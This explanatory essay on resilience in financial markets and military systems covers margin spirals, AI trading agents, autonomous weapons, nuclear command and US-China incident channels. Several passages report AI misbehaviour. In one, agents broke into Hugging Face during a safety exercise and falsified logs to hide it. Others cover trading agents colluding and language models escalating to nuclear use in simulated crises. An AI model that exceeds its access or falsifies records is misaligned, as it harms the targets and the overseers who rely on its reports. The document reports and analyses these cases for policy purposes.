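Recovery can undo more of the damage in a market than on a road, because much of the damage in a market consists of changes in debts and ownership, which people can rearrange afterwards. An exchange can pause trading or cancel some trades, as American exchanges did after the Flash Crash. A central bank can lend to a firm that is short of cash. Creditors can share a loss, as 14 banks did in 1998 when they put about $3.6 billion into the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). But these measures mostly move a loss to someone else. Cancelling a trade, for example, reverses the seller's loss by taking away the buyer's gain. People who design a market to rely on recovery therefore have to decide who will bear the losses.

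In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a former trader and a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, described two ways to fight the forces that amplify shocks. Regulators can act at the source, for example by making banks hold more capital, or after the amplification has begun. His example of the second was the Bank's intervention in autumn 2022. Prices of gilts, which are British government bonds, were falling, and pension funds that had borrowed against them had to sell gilts to raise cash, which lowered prices further. The Bank stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days. It later sold them at a profit, which it couldn't have counted on when it bought them.

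### Who pays, and how that changes behaviour

Suppose a fund can make a trade that earns £10 million in 95 years out of 100 and loses £250 million in the other five. On average the trade loses £3 million a year, so nobody should make it. But if the fund has only £50 million of its own and others absorb the rest of the loss, the fund gains an average of £7 million a year. Charging the fund £10 million a year for that protection would remove the incentive to make the trade, and so would requiring it to hold enough money to cover the whole loss.

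Hall has warned that some firms in the gilt market are in a similar position. Reuters (2026) reports his concern that hedge funds and money market funds based outside Britain have made limited preparations for a crisis, which could increase the need for a bailout. He said risk-taking moved to such funds after regulators tightened the rules for banks.

A traditional remedy is for the central bank to lend only to sound firms, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. This limits the subsidy, but the borrower must have the collateral ready. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. It had not pledged enough collateral in advance to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and regulators closed it.

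Software agents that move customers' savings could leave even less time. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports a speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that even legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm existing safeguards. A bank that has enough cash to repay 20% of its deposits and needs six hours to arrange a loan can survive withdrawals of 3% of deposits an hour, because its cash lasts nearly seven hours. If customers withdraw 10% an hour, the cash runs out after two hours, before the bank can get the loan.

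Reserves also have to be usable. British banks hold more capital than the rules require, partly because drawing on their regulatory buffers can restrict the dividends they pay. The buffers are meant to keep banks lending in bad times, but a bank may cut lending to avoid using them. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November, the committee wants a single buffer that banks could draw on in bad times without automatic restrictions.

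### Margin calls and forced sales

A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers of futures and similar contracts, so that if one side fails to pay, the other still gets its money. It protects itself with collateral, called margin. Each day it collects the day's losses on each contract from the losing side and pays them to the winning side. It also holds a deposit from each member, meant to cover further losses while it closes that member's positions if the member fails.

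A simple rule for the deposit, as a share of a position's value, is

*M* = 2.33 × σ × √*h*

where σ is the typical daily price change and *h* the number of days needed to close the position. If price changes follow a normal distribution, losses exceed this deposit about 1% of the time. With σ = 1% and two days to close, the deposit is 3.3%. If σ doubles in a turbulent week, so does the deposit.

Suppose a fund has 10 in cash and futures worth 100. If the price falls by 5%, the fund pays 5 and has 5 left. At the old rate, it would need a deposit of 3.1 on its remaining position of 95 and could keep the whole position. At the new rate of 6.6%, it needs 6.3. Its cash supports a position of only 76, so it has to sell 19. The higher deposit forces this sale, which may lower the price and raise the deposit again. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen analysed such margin spirals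 in 2009. In March 2020, clearing houses raised their total requirements for initial deposits by roughly $300 billion, just when many firms were short of cash.

The clearing house could instead charge 5% in both calm and turbulent weeks. The fund would then need 4.75 after the fall and wouldn't have to sell. However, the fund would tie up 5 instead of 3.3 on calm days, and in the turbulent week the chance that the deposit falls short would be about 4% instead of 1%. A steadier deposit makes the market more stable but exposes the clearing house to more risk.

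The other members bear part of that risk. If a failed member's deposit runs out, the clearing house typically uses that member's contribution to a shared fund, then some of its own capital, then the other members' contributions. In 2018 a Norwegian power trader, Einar Aas, failed to meet a margin call at a Nasdaq clearing house in Stockholm, and the other members lost €107 million. Members agree to this arrangement in advance, and it gives them a reason to object when deposits are too low.

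Loans against bonds create the same problem even when no clearing house is involved. In a repo, a borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. A lender who advances £98 against £100 of bonds applies a "haircut" of 2%, so a fund can hold at most 50 times its own money in bonds. Without a haircut, there is no such limit. If a fund holds £100 million of gilts with £1 million of its own money and its lenders suddenly require a 2% haircut, the fund has to sell half of the gilts.

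Haircuts on gilts in repo trades outside central clearing are low and often zero. The Bank of England is considering minimum haircuts and more use of clearing houses. Its committee accepts that planned reductions in banks' capital requirements might let funds borrow more, but prefers these targeted reforms to keeping more capital in every bank. A consultation on one of the reductions is due in early 2027, while the Bank has promised only a roadmap for the repo reforms in the first half of that year. Borrowing could therefore rise before any repo reforms take effect.

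The committee found several recent cases of forced or automatic selling. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing contributed to the fall in French government bonds and amplified a sharp drop in AI-related shares after the American midterm elections. In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds had to sell as share prices fell. Spillovers to other markets were limited each time. These loops can all occur without an intelligent trading agent, so a market can be vulnerable before such agents are in use.

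### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Unlike clearing houses, crypto exchanges usually have no members who share losses, so they rely instead on quickly and automatically closing a customer's position when its collateral runs low. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. According to the data company CoinGlass, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders within 24 hours.

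That figure is the face value of the positions, so it overstates what customers lost. At tenfold leverage, $19 billion of positions requires only $1.9 billion of collateral. The count of positions was probably too low, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one liquidation a second, even if 50 occurred.

Closing losing positions did not always protect the exchange. Suppose one trader bets that a $100 coin will rise and posts $10 as collateral, while another bets that it will fall. If the price drops to $85 before the exchange can sell the first trader's position, the second has won $15 but the first can pay only $10. An insurance fund covers the missing $5 if it has the money. If not, the exchange can close the second trader's position as though the price were $90, so that trader gets only $10. Exchanges call this automatic deleveraging, and it keeps them solvent by limiting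 winning traders' profits.

Hyperliquid, a large exchange for such bets, closed about $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. In a December 2025 paper, the researcher Tarun Chitra estimated that the exchange had taken roughly $653 million more from winning traders than necessary. In a later paper, Chitra and colleagues used a different model and estimated the excess at up to $51.7 million. Jeff Yan, a Hyperliquid co-founder, argued that the closures had made users hundreds of millions of dollars by locking in profits at favourable prices.

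These claims use different comparisons. Chitra compared the closures with a cheaper way to keep the exchange solvent, while Yan's argument depends on what would have happened if traders had kept their positions and prices had recovered. A trader who closed at $90 is better off if the price returns to $95, but the exchange didn't know it would. Chitra's two estimates differ by a factor of more than 12, so the size of the excess is uncertain.

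Automatic closure is most harmful to people trying to avoid risk. A trader who owns $1 million of bitcoin and has an equal bet against it on another exchange is protected from a fall. If that exchange closes the bet after a 15% drop, the trader is left with $850,000 of unprotected bitcoin, and a further 10% drop costs $85,000. Traders who expect this may sell their bitcoin as soon as the exchange closes their bets, or offer to buy less on the next bad day, and either response makes a fall worse.

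Some Binance customers used a token called USDe, designed to be worth a dollar, as collateral. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, so the exchange closed positions that it might have left open if it had used a broader set of prices. Binance paid about $283 million to compensate customers affected by this and similar price drops. Averaging prices from several exchanges would reduce such errors, but it would also slow the response if a token really lost its value.

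### Rules that assume disruption will happen

An exchange can also fail because its computers stop. British and European regulators now require financial firms to prepare for such failures as well as try to prevent them. Under the British rules, which took effect in March 2022, a firm must identify the services whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, it sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable disruption, measured partly by how long it lasts. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible circumstances.

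For example, a bank might decide that customers can go without payments for at most 24 hours. If it needs two hours to find a fault, six to rebuild its servers and ten to reload its records, it has six hours to spare. If its cloud provider may take 12 hours to rebuild the servers instead of six, it has none to spare. The calculation is much the same whether the cause was a fire, a bad update or an attack, so the bank doesn't have to predict which one will happen.

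The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more prescriptive about methods. Firms must manage technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and control their dependence on suppliers. European authorities also directly oversee the most important suppliers, and named 19 of them in November 2025. Both sets of rules still require prevention, but are written on the assumption that it can fail.

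The Bank of England's committee takes the same view of disruption from AI. In November 2026 it agreed that the authorities' measures shouldn't be expected to eliminate the effects of disruption but should ensure that the system can contain it, keep critical services going and recover. Each firm can meet this goal even if the system does not, for example if all firms plan to switch to the same backup provider. The Bank is therefore working out with the industry which minimum activities in payments and markets must continue. The first areas they are covering include the settlement of gilt trades. In November the government also brought five more suppliers under its regime for critical third parties.

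In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether regulated firms need "enhanced recovery options for core systems" after a cyber incident. One option would let a bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's Power Banking programme. Others would require key firms to keep a completely separate backup or to be able to rebuild their systems from bare machines. She compared these options with deposit insurance, which lets customers reach their money after a bank fails financially.

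Her proposal concerned damaged systems rather than bad trades. A bank can restore yesterday's records, but it usually can't reclaim shares its agent has sold. A trading agent could also sell into a panic without interrupting any service, and so stay within every impact tolerance.

### The Bank of England on trading agents

The Bank of England's public position on AI in markets became more cautious between October 2025 and March 2026. On 15 October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He mentioned herding as a possible risk to monitor. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) states that risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms planned to use more advanced AI.

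MPs on the Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. The Bank rejected this in April and said it was testing for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June, Breeden explained that agents could amplify a market fall if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted from those their owners or regulators intended. She thought the question now included whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm can use its models well. She suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

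Arithmetic supports her doubt that a person could check every action. If a firm's agents propose 10,000 trades a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, checking a day's trades takes about 28 hours. Staff could still approve the largest trades and set limits for the rest.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in his speech *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Collusion is a different problem from herding. Two agents that learn not to undercut each other may keep the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which costs investors money even on calm days.

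The committee met eight days later and judged that firms still appeared to make limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions, but that safeguards had to keep pace as firms gave agents more authority. Agents that each did what their owners wanted could still destabilise markets together, so the authorities would need to assess protections for the whole system as well as controls inside firms. The committee also wanted rapid answers about liability and redress, and a way to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. Without such records, a bank can't easily reverse a payment or decide who should bear the loss.

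The Bank's October 2025 and November 2026 positions are compatible, because its view of current use changed little while its concern about future use grew. A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 fits this. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% let agents act within defined restrictions, 22% allowed conditional autonomy and only 2% allowed broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 105 full responses, so 2% is about two firms. Two firms could still matter if they traded enough, and these percentages don't measure how much money any agent controls.

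### Whether varied models would steady the market

AI traders may turn out to be less alike than the Bank fears. Hall accepted in 2024 that they could form a new market as diverse as the human one. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, reported in 2025 that language models in classic herding experiments relied more on their own information than people did and followed the crowd less. But the economists could make the models herd by telling them to maximise profit, as most trading firms would want.

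Hall expected more herding, mainly because investors move money to the most successful strategy, so rival strategies shrink. As more money follows one strategy, each trade earns less, and traders borrow more to keep up their returns. He had seen this among people in the 1990s, when funds and banks hired mathematicians to trade as LTCM did. That episode shows that talented traders can come to trade alike, but a single episode among humans can't show how AI models will compete, and Hall presented his expectation as an intuition.

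Different models can also behave alike under the same constraints. If ten firms hold the same shares and use unrelated models, but each has a rule to sell after a 5% loss, all ten sell after a 5% fall, whatever their models predict. If their limits are instead spread evenly from 3% to 12%, only three sell. Hall recommended that every trading algorithm have internal stop limits, which protect the firm that uses them. Regulators who want variety therefore need to compare those limits as well as the models.

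### When a sudden fall is correct

Some large price moves are corrections, although the discussion so far has treated them all as disturbances. Suppose reliable news shows that a £100 share is worth £60. A rule that keeps the price stable at £90 for the day then keeps it too high. Anyone who buys at £90 overpays by £30, and owners who need cash may find no buyer. Lenders who rely on the share price may also keep lending to a company that can't repay.

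It is hard to tell the two kinds of move apart in time to act. Hall pointed out that if a tiny change in prices made a trading model switch from buying to strong selling, a person would find it extremely hard to know whether the model had made an error or found real information. A later rebound suggests that a fall went too far, but by then the forced sales have happened.

A short pause can be worthwhile even if most sudden falls are correct. Suppose four in five are, and a five-minute pause costs 1 when the fall is correct, because people have to wait, and saves 10 when it is a mistake. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. A full-day halt might save 20 when the fall is a mistake but cost 20 when it is correct, for an average loss of 12. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that hold a price in place than against brief pauses.

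The argument is even weaker against rules on borrowing and collateral. The fund that had to sell 19 after its deposit doubled did so to meet the deposit, whatever it thought of the price. Steadier deposits and minimum haircuts reduce such forced sales, while anyone who believes the price is too high can still sell. These rules make trading more expensive on quiet days, and they can't stop many well-funded agents from choosing to sell for the same mistaken reason. To absorb those sales, the market needs buyers who reason differently and have cash to spare.

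## Choosing between the goals in military systems

Designers of military systems can rely less on recovery than designers of market systems, because combat has no buyers or creditors to limit the damage and deaths can't be reversed. They also have to distinguish three aims. A weapon is reliable if it hits its intended target and nothing else. A force is survivable if enough of it still works after an attack. A confrontation has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first or escalating.

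Success at one aim doesn't ensure success at the others. Suppose a country orders an air-defence battery to shoot down every military aircraft that crosses the border, and builds it to keep working after a strike on its headquarters. The battery then shoots down a neighbour's reconnaissance plane that has strayed two kilometres across the border because of a navigation error. The weapon was reliable and the force was survivable, but the two countries may now go to war.

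### Why survivable forces can wait

Crisis stability doesn't rule out war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that under strategic stability, a broader idea, war should start only because someone deliberately chose it, not because someone feared being hit first.

To see how that fear works, suppose a country expects to lose 100 if the enemy strikes first, but only 60 if it strikes first itself. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first gives the smaller expected loss once *p* is above 60%. The enemy can make the same calculation. A country that puts its missiles on alert because it thinks an attack is 50% likely may therefore push the enemy's estimate past 60%, and the enemy's preparations then confirm the first country's fear. The American economist Thomas Schelling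 called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Survivable forces weaken the loop, so making each side's forces more resilient also makes the confrontation more stable. If each side has enough missiles hidden in submarines, striking first prevents little damage because the other side can still retaliate. If the loss from striking first is 95 instead of 60, doing so makes sense only when an attack is more than 95% certain.

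Survivable forces also give people time to doubt an alarm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. If such a system raises one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack is likely once in 1,000 years, only about one alarm in 100 is real. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether anything explodes, but one whose missiles are all in known locations may feel it has to decide whether to launch them before they are destroyed.

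This is the basis for Horowitz's main claim that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to use AI in nuclear systems in dangerous ways. But AI could reduce that confidence. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers on land, and sensor networks might detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

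The danger would grow unevenly as submarines became easier to find. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines and an enemy has a 50% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the enemy finds all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90%, it finds them all more than a third of the time. The real risk could be higher, because one new kind of sensor might reveal every submarine of the same design. Horowitz concedes that nobody can yet test these arguments against experience, since armed forces have barely begun to put AI into nuclear systems.

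### Forces that nobody can call back

Stability and resilience conflict when a force survives by acting without orders. Suppose a group of attack drones can keep choosing targets after the enemy has jammed its radio link. If the two governments agree on a ceasefire while the link is still jammed, nobody can order the drones to stop.

A time limit reduces the problem. If the drones' permission to attack lapses 20 minutes after their last contact, they obey a ceasefire at most 20 minutes late. However, an enemy who can jam them for 20 minutes can stop the attack. A two-hour limit makes the attack harder to stop by jamming, but it also allows the drones to go on killing for up to two hours after a ceasefire. A designer can ease this tradeoff through graceful degradation, with the least reversible actions disabled first. The drones might stop choosing new targets after five minutes and stop attacking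 old ones after 20, but keep the ability to fly home.

Designers of nuclear forces face the same choice on a larger scale. A crewed bomber, unlike a ballistic missile, can turn back after launch. An uncrewed submarine or bomber could stay out far longer than a crewed one and might therefore be harder to destroy, but it has nobody on board to notice that something is wrong. Horowitz cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that in theory could wait for years off an enemy's coast, though experts dispute whether it exists in working form. The United States considered the same choice for its B-21 bomber, and in 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a person in the aircraft, particularly because of its nuclear role.

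The Soviet Perimeter system shows that the effects can be mixed. Horowitz writes that, according to most accounts, the system would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, pass launch authority to local commanders. Nicholas Thompson reported in *Wired* in 2009 that the designers also wanted to restrain their own leaders, who would have less reason to act on a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. But if the sensors had falsely detected an attack while communications were down, the system could have given launch authority to officers who knew less than the leaders they replaced.

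### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, has argued that fast machines could start or widen a war before anyone decides to. He made the argument briefly in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and developed it in his book *Army of None* (2018). He reasons that whoever reacts first has an advantage, so once one side lets its machines return fire without human approval, requiring approval slows the other side's defence. Each side then has a reason to drop the requirement, even if both would prefer a slower fight.

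Opposing forces' autonomous systems react to one another, but nobody has tested them together. Armed forces keep their rules for opening fire secret and try to deceive the enemy's sensors, so designers can describe only their own side's half of the feedback loop. Competing banks don't know each other's algorithms either, but they trade under one exchange's rules and can study records of past trading.

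A small error can then start the loop. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat might mistake a flare for a missile and fire at the ship that launched it. The ship's automatic defences would fire back, and nearby drones would treat both shots as the start of an attack. In the Flash Crash, an exchange's automatic pause interrupted a comparable sequence after a few minutes, but as Scharre puts it, "battlefields lack these fail-safes". No referee can order both sides to stop, and a later agreement cannot undo the attacks. When some losses are irreversible, as in the earlier comparison of designs A and B, a rare failure can outweigh every benefit of reacting quickly.

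### How far the comparison with markets holds

One weakness of the comparison is that weapons take time to reach their targets. Suppose two drone forces are 50 km apart and fly at 150 km/h, so an attack takes 20 minutes to arrive. If a person needs ten minutes to approve each reply, one exchange takes 30 minutes. Removing the person cuts that to 20 minutes, which still leaves time for a telephone call. If the forces are only 500 metres apart, the flight takes 12 seconds, and removing the person makes each exchange about 50 times faster. The argument is therefore much more convincing for machines already at close range than for missiles that take half an hour to cross an ocean.

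A second difference is that either country in a two-sided conflict can stop a runaway loop by reacting less, whereas one restrained trader among thousands changes little. If one side answers every ten shots with 15 and the other answers every ten with five, the loop gain is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the exchange dies out. However, a government known to answer weakly may invite a deliberate attack. A survivable force also eases this problem, because its owner can hold back for the first hour and still reply in full.

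The third reply is that governments will keep the important decisions for themselves. In the more optimistic half of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that leaders want to control escalation and dislike limiting their own options. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and the difficulty of validating AI has slowed the American military's adoption of it. In 2022 the United States declared that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

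This reply is persuasive about launching nuclear missiles, but less so about the hours before a launch. Machines can shape the decision even if leaders make it themselves. If drones destroy much of an army in one morning, its government may fear that it will lose before it can make a reasoned choice. Horowitz thinks such fear could lead a state to plan for launching on warning alone, or to give local commanders launch authority in advance. People in a hurry are also more likely to rely on intuition than on careful reasoning.

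Cyber operations fit the argument better because software reaches its target in less than a second. Agents have already broken into systems without being ordered to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster, describes how nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The same behaviour against a foreign defence ministry could look like an attack by a state.

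Many effects of a cyberattack are reversible, and governments usually need days or longer to establish who was responsible. That delay gives them time to think, unless they have programmed their systems to retaliate immediately. Automatic defence that only closes connections carries far less risk than automatic retaliation because it gives the other side nothing to respond to.

### Friendly fire, a wargame and simulated crises

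No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from weapons accidents and games. The best-documented accidents involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can identify targets and fire with little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The British inquiry into the first case found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft. It also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide and followed their rules. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The battery's ability to work alone was a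 form of resilience, but the battery was more dangerous to its own side when it did so.

In the second case, according to Scharre, a commander ordered the launchers made ready in response to what looked like an incoming missile. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, even though the commander had not ordered it to fire.

According to an American review of the Patriot's performance, published in 2005, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over an area with some 60 batteries. If every flight gave every battery one chance to make a mistake, there were about 2.5 million chances, and an error rate of one in a million would produce two or three wrong engagements. The batteries also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, apparently successfully each time. The Patriot cases are therefore strong evidence that a generally reliable weapon can still kill friendly forces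 when it is used on a large scale. They provide little evidence about escalation, because the aircraft and the batteries belonged to allies who had no reason to retaliate.

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND ran a wargame to study escalation in a future Asian crisis, with human players commanding forces that included many autonomous systems. Players used different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An attack on a crewed ship risks killing people, so sending one shows that a government takes the dispute seriously. A single exploratory game can reveal a path to war that planners had overlooked, but it can't establish how likely that path is,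 particularly since its designers had to invent how the machines would behave.

Later researchers replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting and negotiating to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, sometimes abruptly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. The study had no human players for comparison, and all five models are now several generations old.

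In *AI Arms and Influence* (early 2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. Each turn, a model chose a public signal and an action. The two didn't have to match, so models could bluff. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose to surrender or make a concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a deadline approached.

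Payne's results don't mean that these models would start a nuclear war 95% of the time. A model in such a game can tell or may guess that nobody will die, and its training data contain many stories in which crises end badly. The rules also affect the outcome, since offering many nuclear steps on the escalation ladder makes their use more likely. Even so, the effect of the deadline should worry anyone who plans to ask a model for advice during a crisis, because a government under attack would probably impose the same kind of time pressure.

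### Keeping a person in the decision

Human control of nuclear use is the least controversial remedy, partly because it has so few drawbacks. A leader who trusts the country's submarines to survive an attack doesn't need to save a few seconds. Britain, France, China and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *APEC Summit* (2026) that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in November 2026 reaffirming that a nuclear war must never be fought and pledging to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks.

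A person in the decision helps only if that person can disagree with the machine. If the warning system raises a false alarm every ten years and its officers recognise 95% of them, one gets past the officers every 200 years. Suppose an AI system that raises a false alarm only once a century replaces it. If the officers come to trust the new system so much that they recognise only 30% of its false alarms, one gets past them about every 140 years. False alarms then get through more often, even though the AI system raises a tenth as many.

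Horowitz uses the term "hype period" for the time when people trust a technology more than it deserves. Later, they can trust it too little and ignore a machine that has become reliable. He also notes that developers would have to train a missile-warning model on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Nobody can therefore be sure when its users trust it as much as it deserves.

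The United States has a more general rule for other weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. Weapons must also complete an engagement within the time and area their commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. That clause covers drones that can't receive news of a ceasefire, but the commander decides how long the time limit is.

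China and the United States may have moved towards a broader rule when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", or "superintelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz.

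Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to approve an operation as a whole or each individual strike. One person approving 200 strikes in an hour would have 18 seconds for each, while a single approval at the start would cover strikes that nobody has examined. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even if both governments acted in good faith, because a drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

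### Incident agreements

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks, and brought the two navies together regularly to discuss close calls. Horowitz's version would create a forum where countries share information about military systems that use machine learning, so that accidents are less likely to lead to escalation.

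Such an agreement could also require machines to stay a minimum distance apart, which would weaken the coupling between them. Two patrol drones closing at 100 metres a second meet in 20 seconds if they start 2 km apart, and in 200 seconds if they start 20 km apart. Either side can measure that distance with its own radar. However, countries that want to crowd a rival's ships for political reasons would have little interest in signing, and a rule on distance would not limit cyber operations.

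The United States and China have begun to set up a channel for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Five days later, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to establish the channel and to continue talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

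Progress since then has been slow on the details that matter in an emergency. On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

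The choice of threshold is a version of the false-alarm problem. Counting every unauthorised login may produce so many messages that nobody treats them as urgent, while counting only deaths would bring the warning too late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower threshold that would cover any agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

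Operators can't report an incident before they detect it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but according to its technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, an alert sent as soon as OpenAI knew would have arrived a week after the break-in. An automatic reply would already have happened by then, so the channel is more useful for preventing deliberate retaliation than for stopping a flash war.

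The channel also has to reach the right people. The first AI talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, and a treasury secretary and a vice-premier led them. That arrangement may work for an incident involving a company's runaway agent, but if two navies' drones have just exchanged fire, the message has to reach the officers who can order the drones to stop. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

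A government that receives an alert has to decide whether to believe it, since a state could also call a deliberate attack an accident. Records of what the agents did would make the alert more credible, but they might reveal how the sender's models work, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender could instead share information that a real attacker would withhold, such as the addresses the agents are using, so that the other side can block them immediately.

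## Testing whether a design meets its goals

A company can disturb its own services to test how they respond together, and a regulator can have many firms rehearse the same crisis. Rival navies, however, won't lend each other their drones for a joint test. Joint tests have to cover both how well the systems resist a disturbance and how well they recover from it.

A tester can disturb one component, then several at once, then an input that many components share, and then repeat the tests with a safeguard switched off. The tester records the peak deviation, return time, lost function and spread (the number of components the disturbance reaches). The table gives invented results for the payment service described earlier, whose goal was to complete 95% of card payments in every hour. It assumes failures stay at their peak until normal service returns.

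| What the tester does | Payments failing | Servers affected | Return time | Lost function (percent-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops one of ten servers | 2% | 1 | 1 minute | 0.03 |
| Stops four servers in the evening rush | 30% | 10 | 20 minutes | 10 |
| Gives all ten servers the same faulty list of stolen cards | 40% | 10 | 2 hours | 80 |
| Stops four servers again, with load shedding switched off | 90% | 10 | 3 hours | 270 |

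The service meets its goal only in the first test, so a company that ran only that test would approve it. In the third test, all ten servers work as designed but refuse good cards. Comparing the second and fourth tests shows how much the service depends on one safeguard, since the same fault does 27 times the damage without it.

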